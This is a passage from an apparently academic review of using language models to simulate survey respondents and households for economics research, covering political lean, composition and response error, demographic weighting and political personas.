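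With an open model, a researcher can save the exact version, rerun the simulation years later and read the model's token probabilities. They can also train it further on survey answers. The training data may still be secret. OLMo 3 is unusual in letting outsiders examine the data from several stages of training.

A closed model may be more capable, but its developer can change or withdraw it, or alter the instructions that come with it, without telling users. A researcher can measure how much such changes affect a particular simulation by recording the model's version and the date, and repeating a fixed set of questions at intervals. Closed models also gave fewer valid answers in the 43-model study of American politics.

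Using models from several developers shows how much a result depends on the choice of model. On abortion, a researcher who used only GPT-4o would have drawn very different conclusions about Democrats from one who used only DeepSeek. Using several models takes more work, including adapting more prompts, and their average answers are not necessarily closer to the public's than those of the best single model.

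Agreement between models from different developers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues found that small models trained on a larger model's output picked up its political preferences, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. Models from different companies may therefore share a lean if one was trained on another's output. They can also make the same errors for other reasons. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama come from three companies in two countries, yet on medical care all three were wrong about at least 86 percent of the low-income Chinese respondents.

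## What the lean does to an economic simulation

How much a lean in a model's opinions distorts an economic result depends on how much left- and right-leaning households differ in the behaviour under study, and on how well the model simulates each group. If both groups spend a tax rebate in the same way, a simulation with far too many left-leaning households can still give the right answer.

### Two sources of error

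Suppose a researcher wants to know a policy's average effect on a population made up of several groups. Each group has a share *w* of the population, and the policy has an effect *t* on it, so the true average effect is the sum of *w* × *t* over all the groups. The simulation has its own shares *w*′ and effects *t*′, and its average is the sum of *w*′ × *t*′. The simulated average minus the true one is

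> error = sum of (*w*′ − *w*) × *t* + sum of *w*′ × (*t*′ − *t*)

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, because the *w*′ × *t* terms cancel. The first sum is the composition error (the wrong mix of groups) and the second is the response error (groups' responses simulated wrongly).

In a hypothetical example, half of all households lean left and half lean right. A rebate raises weekly spending by $2 in left-leaning households and $6 in right-leaning ones, so the true average effect is $4. If 80 percent of the simulated households lean left, the simulation gives an average of 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $6 = $2.80, even if the model reproduces each group's response perfectly. If the rebate had raised spending by $4 in both groups, the simulation would have given the correct average despite the wrong mix.

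The table adds some cases in which the model also plays a group wrongly.

| Simulation | Share left-leaning | Effect on left | Effect on right | Average | Composition error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | $2 | $6 | $4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong mix | 80% | $2 | $6 | $2.80 | −$1.20 | 0 |
| Wrong responses | 50% | $2 | $4 | $3.00 | 0 | −$1.00 |
| Both wrong | 80% | $2 | $4 | $2.40 | −$1.20 | −$0.40 |
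| Errors that cancel | 80% | $3.50 | $6 | $4.00 | −$1.20 | +$1.20 |

The simulation in the last row has the wrong mix and the wrong behaviour, but its average is exactly right, so checking only the total would miss both errors. The simulation would fail if the researcher looked at one group separately or tried a policy that affected the groups differently.

Correcting the mix can also help less than the composition error suggests. In the fourth row, the composition error is $1.20, but changing the mix to 50–50 raises the average by only $0.60, from $2.40 to $3.00. The size of the correction depends on the difference between the simulated groups, which is $2 here, while the real difference is $4. If both simulated groups gave the same answer, reweighting would not change the average.

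The formula also applies to levels, such as the share of people who support a tax. An effect is the difference between two conditions, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. If simulated households report spending $50 a week less than real households do, both with and without the rebate, the estimated effect of the rebate is still right. A lean is therefore usually a bigger problem for a poll than for an experiment. The errors do not cancel if the lean has pushed nearly everyone to the same end of the scale, where answers have no room to move.

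### Questions that demand little of a sample

Horton and colleagues defend simulated samples using the example of demand falling as prices rise. Their defence amounts to a claim that *t* is much the same in every group because people everywhere pursue goals within a budget. Economists already act on this belief when they run laboratory experiments on undergraduates at elite universities, partly for convenience but also because they doubt that the choice of subjects matters much.

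The formula strengthens this defence. The average effect always lies between the smallest and largest group effects, so if a price rise reduces purchases in every group, it reduces them on average whatever the mix of groups. In the rebate example, any mix of perfectly simulated households gives an answer between $2 and $6.

Another objection is that models learn from what people say, while economists care about what people do. Horton and colleagues reply that the training text also includes records of purchases and people's explanations of how they plan to bargain. They cite an example from the Book of Proverbs, in which a buyer complains about the goods, then leaves and boasts about the purchase.

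Their simulation of a minimum wage shows how far this defence holds. Simulated employers had to hire one of two dishwashers. One had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour, and the other had none and asked for $13. In half of the scenarios, a minimum wage raised any request below $15 to $15. Across 43 models, the minimum wage shifted hiring towards the experienced worker, as it had in Horton's field experiment with real employers. It did so whether or not the prompt mentioned that the typical wage was $12, but the average increase in experience was about three months with that sentence and about one month without it.

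The defence is weakest where the groups respond in opposite directions. In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents* (Lin, Sun and Yan, 2025), most renters thought that faster growth in house prices would make their household worse off, while most homeowners expected to be better off or unaffected. The proportion of renters in the sample could therefore determine whether the average effect is positive or negative.

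An over-educated sample can distort results even on questions with no political content. Horton and colleagues asked simulated people to value a chance of winning or losing $50. Real people tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. The more capable models mostly gave the expected value, and showed the human pattern most clearly when the persona was "very bad at math". A sample built from their default answers would be too good at arithmetic to represent the public.

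### Behaviour that differs between societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2001) provides the best-known evidence against treating economic behaviour as universal. It reports the results of the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. In this game, one player offers a second player a share of a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any positive amount, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing.

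In industrialised societies, the average offer is typically about 44 percent of the money. In the 15 societies, it ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperation. Individual traits such as age, sex and wealth did not explain the differences.

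No society behaved as the selfish model predicts, so a simulation that showed only that people care about more than their own payoff would have been right everywhere. But a simulation that put the average offer at 44 percent would have been 18 percentage points too high for the Machiguenga and 14 too low for Lamalera. Giving the personas the right ages and sexes would not help much, because the differences were between societies. Countries in the European survey data also still differed after researchers adjusted for education, income and religion.

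These societies are extreme cases, so the gaps should be smaller in a simulation of German or Korean shoppers. The games also measure people's sense of fairness, which probably varies more between cultures than their response to a higher price does. Horton and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for demand curves than for wage bargaining, charitable giving or tax compliance, where the sense of fairness is part of what the economist wants to measure.

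### Expectations that differ by party

In the United States, how people think the economy is doing depends heavily on their party. The University of Michigan surveys consumers about the economy and combines their answers into an index of consumer sentiment. *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It*, a newsletter essay, reports that Republicans' three-month average was 55 points higher than Democrats'. The gap between the top and bottom thirds of households by income was only 13 points.

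The partisan gap reverses when the presidency changes parties. Democrats were about as gloomy in May 2026, under a Republican president, as Republicans were in June 2022, under a Democratic one (University of Michigan, 2026).

Suppose the real population contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and the simulated one is 80 percent Democratic. With a gap of 55 points, the formula gives an average sentiment that is 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 points too low, even if the model simulates members of both parties perfectly. This error is larger than the gap between rich and poor. Under a Democratic president, the same simulated population's average would be too high, so a fixed correction estimated before an election could double the error after it.

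Political groups can be more alike in how their consumer sentiment changes than in its level. In August 2026, sentiment fell in every political group, most sharply among Republicans, according to the University of Michigan's *Less buying power, elevated inflation push down consumer views* (2026). A simulation with too many Democrats could have shown that fall but underestimated its size.

The partisan gap is a clear problem for anyone simulating expectations but only a possible one for anyone simulating purchases, because this evidence doesn't prove that Democrats and Republicans spend differently. People may answer a survey partly to express support for their party and then buy the car they would have bought anyway.

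### Political lean in economic reasoning

A simulated household's reaction to a policy may depend on what effects the model predicts the policy will have. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested whether such predictions have a political lean. They collected 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating whether one thing raised or lowered another. They then used four language models to label which result a supporter of government intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect. For example, a supporter of intervention might expect a minimum wage to sustain employment, while a supporter of free markets might expect it to reduce hiring.

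The pro-intervention and pro-market expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one of the two in 878 of these. Lee and colleagues asked 20 models to predict the results. On average, the models were right 70.3 percent of the time when the result matched the pro-intervention expectation and 59.8 percent when it matched the pro-market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on pro-intervention results, while two recent Claude models were slightly more accurate on pro-market ones. The gap in favour of pro-intervention results was 20.2 percentage points in health care and 1.0 in trade.

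Part of the accuracy gap could arise without any political lean. The published results matched the pro-intervention expectation 57.7 percent of the time, so a model that had learned only this pattern would predict pro-intervention results more often and do better on those findings. Among the models' predictions that matched either side, 59.5 percent were pro-intervention, less than two points above the share in the published results. Making the two sets of findings equally difficult reduced the gap only slightly, to 9.5 points, and does not rule out this explanation.

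The direction of the mistakes is a better measure. Lee and colleagues took the number of wrong answers that matched the pro-intervention view, subtracted the number that matched the pro-market view, and divided by the total number of wrong answers. The result averaged +2.3 percent for closed models and +7.3 percent for open ones. That suggests a modest lean toward intervention in how models reason about the economy, much smaller than the lean in their answers to partisan survey questions. The models were answering as analysts, though, and may reason differently when playing a worried shopkeeper.

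### Tests on simulated households

Most tests of simulated households measure general accuracy rather than political or Western bias. They still give an idea of how large the response errors from other sources are.

In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) simulated a Bank of England survey from February 2023, when British inflation was about 9 percent. They used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, before prices surged, so it could not remember the answer. For each of the 4,472 respondents, they gave the model characteristics such as age, income and housing, along with recent price rises for food, energy and other goods, and asked how much prices had risen over the past year.

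With very random sampling, the model's average answer was 9.4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the real respondents and an official rate of 9.2 percent. But the correlation between the simulated people's answers and those of their real counterparts was −0.01. With the randomness switched off, the correlation was 0.03 and the average was 10.8 percent.

Because the personas copied the real respondents, the simulation had the right mix of ages, incomes and regions, so its remaining errors came from the model's answers rather than from that mix. The largest error involved age. After allowing for other characteristics, real people aged 55 to 64 put inflation 5.0 percentage points higher than those aged 16 to 24, while in the simulation the older group put it slightly lower. The model did better on income and housing, where the differences between groups mostly went in the same direction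 as among real people. An economist could have used this simulation to estimate the national average but would have been badly misled about older people.

The choice of model also affects the results. When Anesti and colleagues removed the information about prices and tried later OpenAI models, the average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later a model was released. They suspect post-training exposed the later models to public discussion of the cost-of-living crisis. A researcher who updated the model halfway through a project could mistake this drift for a change in households' expectations.

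Lin and colleagues gave each simulated household more information: a real person's characteristics (including political affiliation), that person's earlier economic expectations, and social media posts. In one experiment, 500 households predicted inflation and unemployment after events such as a $30 rise in the price of oil. In another, 3,000 answered questions from the 2025 Michigan survey using information from 2024.

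The team scored how similar the shapes of the simulated and human distributions were, with 1 meaning identical. The scores were about 0.8 in most cases and never below 0.5, though the simulated answers were more uniform than people's. The real people's earlier expectations contributed most to the match, and a language model with only a simple prompt failed to simulate the distributions. This is encouraging for anyone who has data on those expectations, which would already contain much of the partisan gap. But a good match for the whole sample does not show that the model simulated Democrats and Republicans equally well.

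*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, covering spending, income, work, housing and expectations. It uses six American household surveys and 32 prediction tasks. Each prompt describes a household's characteristics, its recent history and the state of the economy, and the model predicts what the household did or answered next. The simplest baseline is a forecast that nothing will change.

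Claude Fable 5.1, the best of 13 language models, had 12.2 percent less error than this forecast on numerical questions. A standard statistical method trained separately on each task had 19 percent less. On questions about how households react to a policy or an economic shock, Fable 5.1 reduced the error by 13.6 percent, so its advantage extended beyond routine forecasts.

Some individual errors were very large. When asked what share of a lasting 10 percent rise in income it would spend or give away, the median household answered 5 percent, while three leading models predicted 30 to 40 percent. The error in total spending could be smaller, because the average answer may have been well above 5 percent if a few households planned to spend nearly everything. In another task, about half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the models predicted this for 94 to 100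 percent of them and missed every worker who stopped looking for a job.

HouseholdBench scores models by task, not by the household's party, and has only US data, so it cannot show whether a left-leaning or Western default caused these errors. They are not obviously political. But for an economist, an error this large in how much of a pay rise people spend could matter more than having too many Democrats in the sample.

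### How errors grow when households interact

In a simulated market, unlike in a survey, one simulated person's mistake can affect what the next person does. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes a small economy in which 20 households take turns deciding how much to work and consume. After each turn, a fixed rule raises the price if the household wanted more goods than it produced and lowers it if it wanted fewer. The next household sees the new price and other households' opinions about the economy, so an error can spread through both.

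Adding more households does not reduce an error that they all share. When 1,000 households each misjudge their spending by about $50 in random directions, the mistakes nearly cancel and the average is typically off by less than $2. But if the model makes every household spend $50 too much, the average is also $50 too high.

Repeated spending can then enlarge the error. Suppose real households spend 50 cents of every extra dollar, simulated ones spend 60 cents, and all spending becomes another household's income. A $100 payment leads to $50 of spending in the real economy, then $25, then $12.50, and so on, for a total of $100. In the simulation, the amounts are $60, $36, $21.60, and so on, for a total of $150. Simulated spending is 20 percent too high in the first round and 50 percent too high in total.

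Markets can also reduce an error. Suppose the price in each period equals a constant plus *b* times the price that people expect, and that people always expect a price that is too high by an amount *e*. Once the price settles, it is wrong by

> *b* / (1 − *b*) × *e*

In a housing market, *b* may be positive, because people who expect higher prices buy now and push prices up. If *b* is 0.8, expecting $1 too much makes the price $4 too high. For a crop, *b* may be negative, because farmers who expect a high price plant more and the price falls. If *b* is −0.8, the same mistake makes the price only 44 cents too low. A researcher therefore cannot judge the effect of a biased expectation without knowing how the market responds to it.

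The partisan gap could enter such a loop. If simulated households were too gloomy because too many were Democrats under a Republican president, they might spend less, which would reduce other households' incomes and make them gloomier too. This is plausible, but Hashimoto and colleagues did not test it.

Interaction can also fail in ways unrelated to politics. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in charge of a simulated tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, where they earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. Raising the number of tourists twelvefold increased business revenue 4.6 times, but the extra money stayed with the businesses. Wages hardly changed, and the agents altered only 0.3 percent of menu prices.

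In a simulation by Regmi and colleagues, 20 randomly chosen agents received a cash payment and spent only 3 to 4 percent of it. The paper contrasts this with 20 to 50 percent for human households, but the agents had only about 13 simulated days to spend the money, while estimates for people usually cover months. Still, models in HouseholdBench erred in the opposite direction, predicting too much spending, so no single correction would work for both.

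Replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. After two weeks, the agents' wealth rankings had barely changed (a correlation of 0.96 with their starting positions), but in the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75.

Such results are hard to check against real markets because experiments with people in markets are scarcer than experiments on individual decisions, as *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) points out. Researchers often check only that the totals look realistic. Liu, Wang and colleagues criticise this habit in *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*. They compared agents of the kind used in macroeconomic models with people's answers to a survey of consumer expectations, and found that the agents responded weakly to trends and kept giving the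 same few answers.

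## Conditioning on demographics and country

If a model's default answers resemble the wrong people, researchers can give it personas that match the population's mix of ages, sexes and education levels in a census. This removes composition error for the traits in the personas, but it doesn't address response error, and tests against real surveys have found a lot of it.

### Weighting the cells

The researcher divides the target population into cells, such as women in their thirties with a degree, and looks up each cell's share of the population. They then write personas for every cell, give each persona the questionnaire and average the answers within each cell. To estimate the whole population's average answer, they weight each cell's average by its share.

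Survey researchers call this weighting post-stratification and also use it to correct human samples. The number of personas in a cell does not need to be proportional to the cell's share of the population, because the weights correct for the difference. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, drew 200 to 600 personas for each of 14 combinations of sex and age, so even the smallest groups had a fairly stable average.

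In a hypothetical country, 40 percent of adults have a degree. In a survey, 80 percent of graduates and 50 percent of other adults say they could pay an unexpected $400 bill from savings, which makes 62 percent overall. A researcher simulates this country, but 90 percent of the personas are graduates.

| How the model plays the groups | Graduates | Others | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
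| Correctly | 80% | 50% | 77% | 62% |
| Others too much like graduates | 80% | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| Difference exaggerated | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 62% |

Weighting fully corrects the first simulation. In the second, the total is still 12 points too high, because the model is 20 points off for a group that makes up 60 percent of the population. In the third, the total is right only because the errors in the two groups cancel.

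The weights require the population share of every combination of traits, but census offices may publish only a separate total for each trait. If 40 percent of adults have a degree and 20 percent are over 65, graduates over 65 could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of adults. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a study of human polls, shows that separate totals give only a range of possible estimates, though the range was narrow for Swiss referendums.

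Each added trait also multiplies the number of cells. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education, five ethnic groups and 50 states make 12,000 cells. A typical human survey leaves most of them empty, but a model will produce answers for every one. That is a large part of the method's appeal, but the empty cells have no human answers to check the model against.

### How little a demographic profile reveals

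The group people belong to is usually a weak predictor of what they think. Using the General Social Survey, Chen and colleagues found that Americans' political views explained only about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5 percent in confidence in banks, even though one might expect politics to be more informative than age or sex.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes/no question that divides the public evenly. If group membership explains 10 percent of the variation, 66 percent of one group and 34 percent of the other say yes. If it explains 1.5 percent, the figures are 56 and 44 percent. A model given only someone's group should therefore produce quite varied answers for members of the same group. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, however, political views explained up to 67 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, which would correspond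 to 91 percent against 9 percent in the two-group example.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and erase the differences between groups. Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, had GPT-3.5 play Americans from the World Values Survey and choose between protecting the environment and economic growth. When the personas included only demographic traits, the model matched the real person's answer 38 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was exactly 0. A model that gave every persona the same answer would produce this result. When the personas also included five facts about environmental attitudes and activities, such as donations to ecological groups, agreement rose to 67 percent and kappa to 0.27.

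Both mistakes can occur when a model removes the disagreement within each group by always giving the most common answer in the persona's group. If 56 percent of one group and 44 percent of another say yes, the simulated figures are 100 and 0 percent, and a small difference becomes total disagreement. If the real figures are 70 and 60 percent, both simulated figures are 100 percent and the difference disappears.

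This loss of variety within a group is called flattening. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) cites Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who argue that models should not replace human participants because they flatten and misportray identity groups. A model misportrays a group when it answers as outsiders imagine the group would. Training text makes this likely because people seldom state their age, race and sex when they write online, and a passage that names a group may well come from someone outside it.

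A persona may also push a model to take a position where real people have none. On a question about vaccines in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), 26 percent of respondents chose the neutral option, which the models avoided. Some of those respondents may have had no opinion, while the models' answers are consistent with inferring a position from each profile.

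### Less accurate than the survey average

Real groups often differ only a little, so the simplest baseline for a simulated group is the average answer of the whole survey. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with this baseline, using ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven areas, including health, employment, crime and politics, and the personas described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for the groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey average.

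The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. On some questions about experiences, such as access to services, the models showed no difference between groups that differ in reality. This is a particular concern for public policy research, where the main question may be who can get a service.

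The survey average is a strong baseline. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures how many real members of a group a pollster would have to interview to get an equally good estimate. On the General Social Survey, the average was as accurate as interviewing 36 people from a demographic or political group, but only 11 for supporters of political parties, who differ more from the average. Three small open models scored below 11 on party groups even when the prompt included the survey average. Two larger open models reached 14 and 20, and GPT and Claude models reached between 14 and 65 in the less favourable of two set-ups. So Ratto's result need not hold for every model, particularly when the model is given a real survey result to start from.

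Some of the error may also be easier to repair than the comparison suggests. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compared simulated and real answers for 30 demographic groups. Once each answer option's average error across the groups was removed, the simulated differences between groups had a correlation of 0.54 with the real ones for one model and 0.83 for another. These models may contain roughly accurate information about which groups are above or below average but get the average itself wrong. The paper offers this only as a hypothesis, and it fits poorly with Ratto's finding that models rarely identify the groups that differ most.

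Studies also differ on which groups models represent poorly. Santurkar and colleagues found that people over 65 were among those the models represented worst by default. In Qu and Wang's simulation, the model matched older Americans better than younger ones, and it also did better for men, graduates and the upper and middle classes. The models and questions differed, so both results can be right, but neither shows which groups a new project can safely simulate. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that Pew's latest test found a general tendency to exaggerate. *Necessary for What?* (2026) instead reports flattening and suggests that it may be worse for small groups and combinations of traits.

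*Missing the Margins*, a review of research on how well language models represent people, found that 29 percent of studies reached positive conclusions, but 30 percent of those had not compared several demographic categories or the groups within them. More than a third of the papers did not define the population their findings applied to.

### Rare groups and the order of details

Advocates of silicon samples often recommend them for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Shor and colleagues tested this with 30 policy questions from a 2021 American election survey of more than 17,000 people. Each persona copied one respondent's demographic traits and party. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. The error is the difference between real and simulated support for a policy, averaged over the questions. The last column is the share of questions on which the simulated and real majorities agreed.

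| Group | Respondents | Average error | Correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10 points | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 17 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 points | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 50% |

The evidence does not clearly support Shor and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy falls substantially for rare groups such as Black Republicans. The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for white ones, so the model was poor at simulating Republicans in general. It chose the wrong majority far more often for Black Republicans, but an error of the same size is more likely to flip the majority when a group is closely divided. With only 121 real respondents, the survey's own figures also have a margin of error of up to about 9 points. Still, a simulation that gets the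 majority wrong on half of the questions is no use for finding out what a hard-to-reach group thinks.

The error averaged about 21 points across Democrats, independents and Republicans, weighted by group size. This was twice the error for the whole sample, because the groups' errors partly cancelled out when combined.

Even the order of the details in a persona can change the result. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of 200 respondents and shuffled the details 100 times, leaving the facts and wording unchanged. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent. Support for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, ranged from 44 to 58 percent, so the order could change whether a majority was in favour.

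Part of this variation could be chance. If the model drew each of 200 yes/no answers independently, the total would vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, even if the order of the details stayed fixed. The trade result varied by 2.8 points, which is within that limit. The abortion result varied by 4.0 points, and chance could explain at most 3.3 at that level of support, so order probably mattered there. A researcher can separate the effect of order from chance by also repeating a single fixed order. Shuffling the details from one persona to the next at least prevents one arbitrary order from affecting the whole sample.

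### Personas in other countries

Qu and Wang asked simulated respondents from six countries their question about the environment and economic growth. The surveys dated from 2010 to 2014, and the prompts for Brazil, Japan and Sweden were in the local language. Kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa. GPT-3.5 therefore predicted Japanese and South African respondents' answers from their profiles almost no better than chance.

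The paper concludes that the model works better for Western, English-speaking and developed countries, but its evidence for the role of language is weak. Across the six countries, kappa had a correlation of 0.97 with being Western, 0.56 with being developed and only 0.10 with speaking English. South Africa, where the prompts were in English, had the lowest score. Even the 0.97 correlation depends on two Western countries, the United States and Sweden, and on a single question. One can reasonably expect worse results outside the West, but this test cannot establish how much worse or why.

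Naming a country can also turn the personas into national stereotypes. Chen and colleagues found that on World Values Survey questions, the answers of two Claude models and a large Llama model depended more tightly on country than real people's answers do, for nearly all 32 combinations of question and country. This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to most national averages, because the average can move in the right direction while the disagreement within the country disappears.

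Kim and Cho's test is more demanding because its personas were much richer. The chip company NVIDIA had published profiles of about a million fictional Koreans whose age, education, occupation and region match official statistics, each with a life story written by a language model. Kim and Cho had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a Korean questionnaire in the role of about 8,000 of these people, and had EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, do the same. They compared the answers with those from the Korea Media Panel Survey, which interviews about 8,700 people in person. Eight of the measures were simple facts, such as whether the person had used generative AI, a messaging app or a video streaming service.

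After weighting by age and sex, the average error in 2024 was 17.0 percentage points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE. The simulated panel had the same mix of ages and sexes as the survey, so that mix cannot explain the errors. In a second run for 2025, the average errors were 19.4 and 15.2 points. Predicting the 2025 national average for every combination of age and sex would have given an error of only 12.0 points. This Korean result parallels Ratto's comparison, using detailed life stories and questions about behaviour.

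Gemini associated digital services too strongly with youth, and underestimated streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points. Among people who used streaming services in 2025, about 77 to 95 percent of every age group actually watched short videos. EXAONE's errors depended less on age, but it answered yes too often overall. EXAONE was closer to the survey on four of the eight services and Gemini on three, with no clear difference on the eighth. Using a model from the target country can therefore improve accuracy on some questions and reduce it on others.

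Some errors were unrelated to who the personas were. Only 13.7 percent of Koreans had used generative AI in 2024, but both models put the figure near 40 percent, closer to the 31.6 percent the survey found a year later, possibly because the models or the life stories reflected a later date. The questionnaire also described short videos as an "OTT" service, a term Koreans associate with subscriptions such as Netflix. Removing the term and naming YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok raised Gemini's figure from 32 to 77 percent. No human group answered the reworded question, so it is unclear how much real people's answers would have changed.

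### Where demographic personas helped

The earliest successes came from American elections. Kim and Cho recount that Argyle's team gave GPT-3 backstories based on real survey respondents and reproduced both the distribution of opinions and the links between them reasonably well. Shor and colleagues discuss later work in which results got worse without party and ideology, so demographics alone probably do not explain most of this success. Demographics still have some value for predicting votes. In Qu and Wang's test, personas with only demographic traits had a kappa of 0.145 for the choice between Democrats and Republicans, compared with 0 on the environment.

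*Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) found that personas drawn at random from a group's overall demographic distribution were enough to simulate the group's opinions, without records of individual people. Generating 5,441 answers cost less than a dollar. The model leaned towards harmless answers on sensitive topics. The paper recommends the method for preliminary testing before a real survey. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes a study in which some models reproduced the overall and subgroup patterns of a European survey but often got individual respondents wrong.

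Personas seem most likely to help when a trait affects the answer directly. In Anesti and colleagues' simulation of British inflation expectations, differences by income and housing mostly went in the right direction, but the difference by age did not. A model can reason from someone's rent or mortgage, while with age it mainly has to guess what older people are like. This is only a rough guide, because Ratto found that models can also erase group differences in practical experience.

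Longer profiles do not reliably solve the problem either. Verasight added voter-file and attitude data to its personas, told the model to reason before answering and switched to a better model. Accuracy did not improve reliably across questions, and the estimate of Donald Trump's job approval got worse.

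## Conditioning on political views and values

Party and ideology usually predict opinions better than age or education, so a researcher can add them to the persona, along with the person's answers to questions about values. The models' answers match such descriptions closely, often more closely than real people's answers match their own party's positions.

### Six political views and one snow shovel

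In their price-gouging experiment, Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the shop that sells snow shovels for $15. They gave it six political personas, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and four new prices: $16, $20, $40 and $100. GPT-4 answered 100 times for each of the 24 combinations, or 2,400 times in total.

Socialist and leftist personas condemned the price rises, while conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant. The personas generally rated larger rises as less fair, and even a few conservatives objected to a price of $100. At $20, the price in the original study, the left-leaning personas chose "unfair" or "very unfair" every time. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same, which would be unlikely among 100 real conservatives.

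GPT-4 may have memorized the original study, so the team varied the question. GPT-4 wrote ten new versions, such as a bakery that raises its prices before a holiday, and ten more intended to make people answer differently. Right-leaning personas generally remained more tolerant, and no version reversed the order. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on the original snow-shovel example. The tests don't rule out broader memorization, because a model that had learned only that libertarians accept market prices would pass them all. A person might also have written harder versions than GPT-4 did.

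Translating the question into ten languages changed the pattern. Liberal personas became slightly more tolerant than moderate ones, and conservative personas were about as tolerant as moderates. Horton and colleagues suggest that the labels mean different things outside English. In much of Europe, for example, "liberal" describes someone who favours free markets. A multilingual simulation should therefore describe a person's position on taxes or markets instead of translating an American label.

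The size of the political effect is harder to judge. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), each extra dollar lowered the average rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points, so raising the price to $100 instead of $16 lowered it by 0.3 to 0.8 points. In the translated version, replacing "moderate" with "socialist" in the persona lowered the rating by 0.6 points, about as much as that $84 difference in price.

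Kahneman's results cannot show whether that is right for people, because they include only the overall share who objected to the $20 price, 82 percent, with no breakdown by politics. A researcher can easily match an overall figure by adjusting the mix of personas. If every left-leaning persona objects and no right-leaning one does, making 82 percent of the personas left-leaning gives the same result.

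### Matching votes with backstories

American election surveys record both people's politics and their answers, and Lisa Argyle's team used them for the most influential early test, *Out of One, Many* (2022). The team wrote short first-person backstories for respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each backstory gave the person's race, sex, age, party, ideology, interest in politics and church attendance, and whether they discussed politics with family and friends. The backstories for 2012 and 2016 also included the person's state and feelings about the American flag. The text ended with "In 2016, I voted for", and the team compared the probabilities that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, gave to the two candidates.

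| Election | Republican candidate | GPT-3 | Survey respondents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mitt Romney | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | Donald Trump | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

The tetrachoric correlation compares each simulated vote with the matching person's vote. It treats a yes/no choice as the visible result of a hidden, continuous preference, and usually gives higher values than an ordinary correlation. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not include the 2020 election result. The model overestimated Trump's share of the 2020 vote by 6 points, which is the opposite of a left-leaning error.

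Party accounts for much of this success. The simulated and real votes agreed for 97 percent of strong partisans but for only 53 to 62 percent of pure independents, for whom chance agreement would be about 50 percent. When the team removed details from the backstories, party was more predictive than ideology. Assuming that all strong partisans voted for their own party's candidate would probably have worked as well as GPT-3 did for that group.

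Argyle's team asks for more than matching totals. "Algorithmic fidelity" is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. It has four requirements:

- Readers cannot tell the model's replies from people's.
- Readers can infer the persona's background from its replies.
- The replies follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
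- Opinions, background and behaviour are related to each other as they are among people.

The team set no numerical thresholds. It wanted repeated evidence from several sources, and separate evidence for each subject area.

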